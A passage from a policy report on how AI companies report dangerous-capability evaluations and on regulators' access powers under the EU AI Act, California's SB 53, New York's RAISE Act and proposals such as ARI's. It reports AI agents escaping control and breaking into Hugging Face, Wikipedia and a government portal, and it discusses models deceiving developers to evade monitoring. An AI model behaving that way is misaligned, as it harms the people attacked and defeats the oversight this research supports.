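| **Reasoning** | The conclusion; its effect on the company's actions; evidence that could have changed it | How much each test contributed; whether the company registered its criteria in advance |

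A company without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison.

For each test, the company must also describe the kind of attacker it has in mind, give a sample question and answer, and state what a high or low score would show. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The company registers in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger, because multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work. The company cannot quietly raise the mark to 70% after the model scores 65%, because it has already registered 60%.

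Other criteria concern how the company reached its decision. The report should state how long staff had to study the results before release, whether they disagreed, and how much the model might improve over the next three to six months. An auditor of the Mythos 5 decision would have to ask some of these questions in private interviews, but under STREAM the answers would be public. A company can withhold hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

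STREAM grades only how well a company reports its tests, so a company can earn full marks for badly designed tests if it describes them well enough for readers to see the flaws. Graders also score only the tests that appear in the report. The company is supposed to mention any other important evidence behind its conclusion, but readers will notice a missing confidence interval much more easily than a missing test.

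### What "no significant uplift" leaves out

Uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform with AI than without it, need more detail than STREAM's first version requires. McCaslin and colleagues point to existing formats such as CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, followed CONSORT, and their trial shows how much a short summary can hide. (One of them, Luca Righetti, also helped write STREAM.)

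In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

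A company could truthfully summarise this as "no significant uplift", but the full figures do not establish whether AI helped or hindered. Only nine people finished, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. A reader who saw only the summary might conclude that AI did not help, and one who also saw the percentages might think it hindered.

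The trial was also less sensitive than Hong and colleagues had intended. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To get more from the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that it helped at 85.5%. (The interval for the main result has the same upper limit but measures something different.) People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 steps. These results suggest that the AI models probably gave these novices modest help, and that an effect larger than 2.6 times is unlikely. The evidence is weaker than a planned analysis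 would have given, because the researchers chose this method after seeing how few people had finished. But other statistical models they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

These details could change a threshold decision. Suppose a framework required stronger safeguards once AI doubled a novice's chance of success. Both intervals include a doubling, so a company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a capability would have to apply the safeguards. A reader told only that there was "no significant uplift" might conclude that the models fell short of the threshold.

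A reader in late 2026 also needs to know that the trial used mid-2025 models and that participants had four hours of training in using them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also disclose that they lowered the success threshold for virus production after the study ended, but before they knew which group each participant was in. A less careful report could have omitted this change, and readers would not have known to ask whether it favoured one group.

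### The EU's Model Report

The European Union's format covers a company's whole risk assessment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits its signatories to two main documents, a safety framework and a Model Report that shows how the company applied its framework to a particular model (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Signing is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways.

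The Code is most demanding about the reasoning behind a decision. Before putting a model on the market, the company must:

1. identify the serious, large-scale risks that the model poses;
2. analyse each one, using evaluations, risk modelling and estimates;
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable under criteria set out in its framework;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and assess the model again.

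A company must report its actions to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, compares Model Reports to system cards that companies give the office before or at release.

The company must justify its acceptance criteria in the framework. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. An outsider could later compare these estimates with what happened, which is a useful test of how well a company understands its own models.

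The Model Report must also specify how the company intends the model to operate, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Readers can then judge strange behaviour in a test against that specification. A model that refuses a task may be malfunctioning or behaving as intended, and the transcript alone may not show which.

The Code requires full evaluations to meet the standards in a technical appendix, but exempts quicker checks during development. By default, companies must address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code encourages new methods if a company can show that they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

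At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework. Adequacy and compliance reviews address the same questions, but here the company answers them itself.

### The OECD's questionnaire

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much looser reporting format for the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023. Its original questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, covers topics ranging from cybersecurity to digital literacy.

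Companies use the form to describe how they test systems before moving beyond development, whether outside experts take part, and how the results inform their response to risks. The question closest to addressing uncertainty is whether they use risk metrics and "with what caveats". The form has no question about human baselines or the effort made to draw out a model's capabilities. Because the answers describe general practices, a company could complete the form without reporting any test scores.

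According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that a company is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may remove a company from its public list for inaccurate answers or for conduct that contradicts its report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem.

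The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Digital Policy Alert reports that participants in an earlier pilot had complained about repetitive questions and unexplained terms, and worried about the confidentiality of their answers. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, with a simpler form and separate questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that use them. More than 50 organisations, ranging from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon to a preparatory school, had already pledged to complete it. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list.

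A reporting form that suits a school may spread good habits widely, but it cannot include the detail needed to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. STREAM is much more useful for that purpose, and the EU's Model Report is much better for showing how the test results led to a decision.

### Formats for reporting incidents

On 5 September 2026 OpenAI promised to share, within weeks, a framework for reporting cyberattacks by "escaped AI agents", according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). A breakout that spring had led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany, and OpenAI had not reported it. The company said it was also reviewing how it reported such cases and working with dozens of regulators worldwide.

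An incident format has to specify details that a test format does not, such as which events to report, to whom and how soon. Omissions are also harder to spot, because a reader may not know that the incident happened. The company may not know either, so a duty to report known incidents would not have revealed the break-ins by Anthropic's models any earlier.

The EU's Code deals with this better than a reporting form alone could. Its signatories recognise that they need to keep records before they notice an incident, because by then evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". They also recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

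A reporting format written by OpenAI would help readers understand the company's incidents, but they could compare its record with Anthropic's only if both companies used the same definitions. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 shared criteria to help policymakers understand incidents across different settings and identify high-risk systems.

### How much companies disclose

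The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score AI developers out of 100. The 10 developers in the first edition, from October 2023, averaged 37. The researchers contacted 19 developers for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and 14 supplied reports against 100 indicators. The average rose to 58. It fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the researchers concluded that earlier progress had deteriorated.

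That fall is hard to interpret. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology and policy changed. The 2024 average also covered only developers willing to supply a report. Harder indicators or the inclusion of more reluctant companies could lower the average even if no company became more secretive. To measure the trend properly, the researchers would need to score the same companies on the same indicators each year, even as some of those indicators became less relevant.

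The 2025 edition gives stronger evidence about what companies leave out. They tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but said less about methods, outside involvement, reproducibility, and overlap between test questions and training data. Formats like STREAM are designed to obtain most of these details. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

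The Future of Life Institute's survey can fill some of these gaps because companies answer it directly, but their answers depend on the questions. OpenAI reported in the 2025 survey which versions of o3 its outside assessors had received, but the complaint about too little time came from METR instead.

### Frozen tests and template answers

Critics worry that a fixed format would lock in tests that are still immature, just as a law that named specific tests would. STREAM avoids this by letting companies choose their tests.

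But a format can become outdated even if it names no tests. STREAM's first version is for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that many biology benchmarks are approaching saturation, where models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. Anthropic's strongest single signal for CB-2 came from a trial with people rather than a benchmark. A company could therefore follow STREAM perfectly and still be reporting some of its least informative evidence.

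STREAM also has no criterion on whether the model had seen the questions in training or recognised that it was being tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer format based on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice, covers both, as well as gaming. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise STREAM as testing improves, and any regulator that adopted it would need a timetable for revising its own version.

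Companies may also learn to write reports that fit the template but reveal little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to show how its practices fit California's disclosure law and the EU's Code, lists sources for its risk assessments that include literature reviews, market analyses and "model-independent information", all terms that also appear in the Code. This is natural in a compliance document, but readers learn little from the list about how OpenAI assessed any particular model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, could help a new company get started, though a careless company could use it to appear thorough.

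A company can answer a general question about how it developed a test without revealing the test's weaknesses. McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent this by asking specifically what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. To hide a weakness, the company would then have to omit an answer, which a grader would notice, or give a false one, which an auditor could check.

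Several STREAM criteria award a full point for justifying an omission. For example, a company that never compared its automated grader with human experts can earn the point by briefly explaining why. That is fair in a reporting standard, but it means that a rising score would not prove that testing had improved. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports predate STREAM, so they are a useful baseline for judging whether later reports contain better tests or only better documentation.

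If all companies had to run the same tests, readers could compare models directly, which is a large advantage over standardizing only how companies describe their tests. A company also could not choose tests on which its model looked harmless. But the tests would go out of date, and companies could train their models on them or adjust the models until they passed. If only the descriptions are standardized, companies can replace old tests and outsiders have a better chance of repeating the new ones, but scores on different tests are still not comparable, even when the tests are well described.

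Companies could combine the two approaches by running a few shared tests and describing all their own tests in a common format. When a shared test became too easy, they could run it alongside its replacement for one round of releases, so that readers could relate the old scores to the new ones. If regulators can start with only one approach, they should choose the common format, because threshold decisions like the one on Mythos 5 depend on several kinds of evidence and a shared test would cover only part of it.

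## The case for giving regulators direct access to evaluation data

Even in the best standard format, a model report contains only what the company wrote. Supporters of direct access want a public authority to see the transcripts, scores, settings and internal memos behind a threshold decision.

The main argument for direct access is that only a public authority can make a company hand over its evaluation data. METR's staff see a great deal at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to show it to them. When OpenAI offered METR a narrower project than the one METR had proposed, METR could only accept or decline. A regulator with legal powers doesn't have to negotiate for access, and it can examine companies that would never agree to an outside review.

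A regulator could also compare companies confidentially. It might collect the raw runs of each company's coding tests, count cheating the same way in all of them, and learn which model was most capable without publishing anything useful to a competitor. Third parties can make such comparisons too. METR did something similar in its Frontier Risk Report, but it had to work with what the companies gave it.

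Finally, a regulator can act on what it finds, but only if a legislature has given it the power to do so. An assessor can only advise, publish or complain. In May 2026 the White House was considering a federal review of new models before release, which would not necessarily have allowed the government to block a model. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

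### Four kinds of access

"Access" can mean anything from a short quarterly letter to a copy of the model.

| Kind of access | What the regulator gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled summary** | The company's own account of its tests and risks, at fixed times | The company decides what to include |
| **Duty to keep records** | Nothing at first, but the evidence still exists if someone asks for it | Nobody may ever ask |
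| **Answer to a formal request** | Particular documents, data or explanations by a deadline | The regulator must know what to ask for, and the company may answer narrowly |
| **The regulator's own testing** | Use of the model itself, perhaps with its code and weights | It takes skilled staff, equipment and time |

Anthropic, for example, attributed Mythos 5's low virology score to the model's short answers. A summary would give the regulator the score and that explanation. A duty to keep records would preserve the answers, and a formal request would let the regulator read and re-mark them. If the regulator could test the model, it could ask for longer answers and see whether the score went up.

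### The powers in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the widest powers of this kind over general-purpose models. The heaviest duties fall on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause serious, large-scale harm. *Article 55* of the AI Act requires these companies to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, document their attempts to make the models misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also send the office their Model Reports.

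*Article 91* of the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask for the information behind those reports. The Commission may request the documents that the Act requires a company to draw up, or any further information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The company "shall supply" the information, and it remains responsible for errors even if its lawyers write the reply.

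The article's wording on further information matters most for threshold decisions. Because the Act requires sound evaluations, the Commission could plausibly demand transcripts, mark sheets and internal memos to check whether an evaluation was sound. It could not use the article to collect material unrelated to compliance.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before testing a model. It can then test the model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A company that answers a formal request evasively therefore gives the office a reason to test its model.

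The Commission's procedural rules describe what such a test could involve. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the access it demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation and may include:

- the ordinary software interface and the company's internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
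- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs;
- everything the company's own employees can use.

The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. On paper, this goes further than METR's agreement with Anthropic, which gives access to model architecture only by exception. It is also close to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

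The Commission may order the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power is sensible because a company that could read the Commission's questions might prepare its next model for them, which would make the test much less valid.

The same rules change who decides what is secret. In METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. By contrast, once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and describe each redaction. If the company fails, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose confidential information when there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company at least a week to object.

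In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. A company facing a fine gets more time, with at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists refusing access to a model, ignoring a request, and giving incomplete or misleading answers among the grounds for a fine. This part of the Act most clearly separates it from a voluntary agreement, because withholding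 evidence is an offence even if the model turns out to be safe.

It is less clear how far these powers reach models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 covers risks from development, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The question has practical importance because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. A company could reasonably contest a demand for the weights of a model it had never offered to anyone.

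### The first requests for information

Companies' duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August, but that is probably too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them by then.

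Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other covered copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Other accounts do not distinguish between the two. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) applies the figure of more than 30 companies to the requests as a whole, and Arab48 says the Commission was reviewing that many companies' replies on safety and security in October. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions under Article 55. The detailed safety questions therefore probably went to a much smaller group. The Commission has not named the recipients,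 and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

Companies would be unwise to treat the requests as optional because of their title, "Simple request for information". Article 91 gives model providers no option to decline, and Mondaq describes requests to them as legally binding. The Act has a separate simple request for some AI systems, as distinct from models, which a company may decline to answer but may not answer misleadingly.

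To prepare to do more than review documents, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, who can tell a regulator what to ask for. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

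A threat to recall a model is only as credible as the evidence supporting it. So far the public knows that the Commission asked questions and received replies, but not whether it obtained any raw evaluation data or found anything the companies had left out. The EU's experience is therefore good evidence that a legislature can write strong access powers, but there is still very little evidence of how well those powers work.

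### What California and New York require

The American state laws rely mainly on published information and summaries. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers above the revenue and computing thresholds that Illinois later adopted for its audits.

These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security if published, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years.

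A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The office doesn't automatically receive the full assessment or the data behind it. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so companies have less reason to omit information for fear of publicity.

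Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition covers four situations:

1. someone tampers with or steals model weights, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk, such as one involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, causes actual harm;
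3. a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
4. outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it only if it fitted the fourth description, which leaves much to the company's judgement. This is a significant gap, because a serious break-in that hurts nobody is the kind of early warning a regulator most needs.

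The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That may matter to a company just above the revenue threshold, but it would hardly affect OpenAI or Google.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed after the legislature first passed it brought it close to California's law, with similar frameworks, public reports and trade secret protection. The main differences are a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and a dedicated regulator. Companies must report an incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

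The shorter deadline gives the state an earlier but less complete warning. After three days a company may know little more than that something went wrong, so an incident report is most useful when the regulator can ask follow-up questions. Neither law creates a power to test the model, as Article 92 does. To get documents beyond those the laws require, the attorneys general must rely on their general powers to investigate.

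### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Two government bodies already test advanced models without such powers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised it.

Companies have given both bodies models before release, sometimes with weaker safeguards or with information about how the safeguards work. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway reports that these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI concentrates on national security, particularly cyberattacks and biological weapons. Even without legal force, the agreements have an advantage, because government testers can draw on secret intelligence and may know things about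 those threats that a company or METR cannot.

The two institutes have published some of their results, including joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But what they say publicly about an unreleased model depends largely on their agreement with its developer. They can tell a company privately that its safeguards are weak, and the company may fix them before release, but neither institute can order it to.

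A company that refuses access, or offers it too late to affect a release, breaks no law. Hatheway also doubts that CAISI is independent, because CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Government testers who rely on a company's goodwill for access to its next model may feel the same pressure to stay on good terms with it as private evaluators do.

Companies in the United States may now face political consequences for refusing. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models under unspecified criteria. If so, companies may feel less free to refuse than their agreements suggest. But pressure without published criteria is a poor substitute for a legal power, because outsiders cannot tell whether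 the government acted on evaluation data or on something else.

### A proposal for regular confidential filings

ARI wants the federal government to have continuous visibility into AI companies. Its plan would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

These companies would file a confidential report every quarter on how much of their research and development AI was doing. If that changed materially between reports, they would have to tell the government within four business days of discovering the change. ARI modeled this on American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and report major events quickly.

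Under ARI's plan, the filings would be based on figures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that a person had reviewed. Companies' own estimates would only supplement these figures. That is a sound choice, since METR gave almost no weight to Anthropic employees' estimates of their productivity. The government would also receive at least some evidence of the kind that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

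Most of the filings would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Companies would still have to publish summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish combined figures each year. Companies would also have to keep internal records. They could face penalties for destroying required records or knowingly making false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure or for an honest mistake they corrected. This gives a company less reason to word bad news vaguely.

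The quarterly filings cover only automated research, so they would not include the evidence behind a decision on biological weapons. For other risks, ARI's proposal relies on government examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at large banks. One team would test models against the thresholds in each company's framework, and another would inspect its safety practices. ARI says the government needs both, because a model test can show that a company ignored a threshold and an inspection can show that it skipped a test.

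ARI would let licensed private verifiers take over some compliance reviews if enough competent ones emerged, but the government would always keep the adequacy reviews. This avoids the problem with the FRONTIER Act, which would have a private firm decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

The table below compares the main arrangements.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | UK and US institutes | ARI's proposal |
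|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scheduled summary** | Model Report, for companies that follow the code of practice | Quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Largely follows California | None required by law | Quarterly filing on automated research |
| **Records** | Technical documentation; incident records | Unredacted information for five years | Largely follows California | None required by law | Internal records on automated research |
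| **Formal request** | Binding, with fines for incomplete answers | Attorney general's general powers | Attorney general's general powers | No power to compel | Inspection if a filing or incident warrants it |
| **Own testing** | Yes, up to employee-level access | No specific power | No specific power | Yes, if the company agrees | Yes, from the start |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million, if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Left to legislation |

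### California's suit against OpenAI

California's investigation of OpenAI shows how a state seeks information when it has no regular access. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

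On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

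The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the passage from CyberScoop's report. Bonta's office also said that the scale of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

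OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI company has identified. He pointed to the technical report and the independent report OpenAI had published, and said it would continue to share information with the state.

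No court has tested either side's account, and the two accounts may contradict each other less than they seem to. Briefings are summaries, so a company could give several in good faith and still not hand over the logs and messages that state investigators wanted.

The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The public has only the total, while the test transcripts would show which cases were serious.

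The suit may eventually produce that evidence. Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, when each side must disclose evidence to the other, could give a fuller account of what happened. But discovery could take a long time, and a settlement might end the case first. The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. Courts can count violations in other ways, but the orders and the evidence are likely to matter more than the penalties.

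Like California, other states had to ask for information after the attack. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, ordered OpenAI to appear in an investigation under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the attack. According to Detrow and Myrow, 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

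A demand to preserve records protects only the records that still exist when it arrives. A standing duty to keep test logs would have covered the months before the attack, when, according to the complaint, OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government health-statistics portal. The states might then have argued about which logs they were entitled to see without worrying about whether the logs still existed.

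The case also gives some reason to doubt that a power to request information is enough. California had a subpoena and says it still did not get what it asked for. The EU can back its requests with heavier fines, and the Commission can go on to test the model itself, but a determined company could also contest the scope of an EU request.

### Whether regulators could use the data

Critics doubt that governments have staff who can interpret the evidence. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. She concludes instead that governments and philanthropists should pay for independent research institutes with their own computers.

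More data would worsen the shortage of people to read it. Three outside reviewers at OpenAI, investigating a single incident, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they did not fully trust. A regulator that demanded every transcript from every large developer would have the same problem permanently. It could also create false confidence, since a company could truthfully announce that the government had all its data when nobody had read it.

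The EU has tried to bring in outside experts. The Act's scientific panel has 60 members, and the Commission may appoint panel members or other independent experts to test models on its behalf. But it must consider any contract an expert has had with an AI company in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The rule is a reasonable protection against bias and does not automatically bar them, but it reduces an already small pool of candidates.

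ARI expects a shortage of time to limit the government before a shortage of skill does. It thinks that special hiring and pay rules, like those at the national laboratories, could keep a core of experts in public service, and that private verifiers could later help with the volume of work. The pay rules would help, but ARI does not show that they would be enough to compete with AI companies for the same people.

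A regulator with a small staff can do useful work if it chooses its cases carefully. Companies sometimes say which decisions they were least sure of, as Anthropic did with the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5. The regulator could demand the complete file on that decision and give it to a few specialists. They might need weeks to review it, but they would not need to match Anthropic's whole research staff. The file would be more useful to them than limited data on everything the company does.

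### What a summary can hide

Summaries are short enough for a small staff to read, but they contain only what the company thought important. METR could tell that Anthropic's public risk report understated the pace of its research only because it had also seen the private version. The official who receives California's quarterly summaries has nothing to compare them with.

A summary can omit important findings without being dishonest. "No significant uplift" would have been a true summary of the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, but an official who saw only that phrase would have missed most of what the trial found. Medicine regulators can analyse raw trial data themselves, so they don't have to rely on such phrases.

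Summaries are still worth having if the regulator can check them. It could pick a few statements at random from each filing and demand the transcripts, scores and settings behind them. The company would not know which statements the regulator would choose, so it would have to take care over all of them. Checking a sample would take far fewer people than reading everything, and the regulator could check more statements from companies whose earlier summaries were misleading.

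Random checks work only if the evidence still exists. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of what they publish, but these may not include the transcripts of a test that a company only summarised. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have gone further, requiring developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the testing, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

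## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the company report truthfully

A regulator that checks only a sample of a company's statements leaves most of the checking to outside auditors. The Illinois audit law and California's SB 813 both let the AI company choose and pay its auditor, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. AB 1405 adds some limits on other ties between the auditor and the company. Legislators in both states are relying on professional rules and reputation to keep paid auditors honest.

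This argument has some merit, because an auditor's opinion is worth buying only if other people believe it, so an auditor known to be lenient should lose business. Scholl recounts that clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, an energy company it had audited.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, instead conclude from the same case that someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor. Andersen was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron, and it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Andersen's reputation did suffer in the end, but fear of that damage had not made the firm speak up.

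### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this question comes from pollution control. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to change how factories got their auditors.

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The system had several protections that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified the audit teams and reviewed each certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

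Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules as a control group and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system with four parts:

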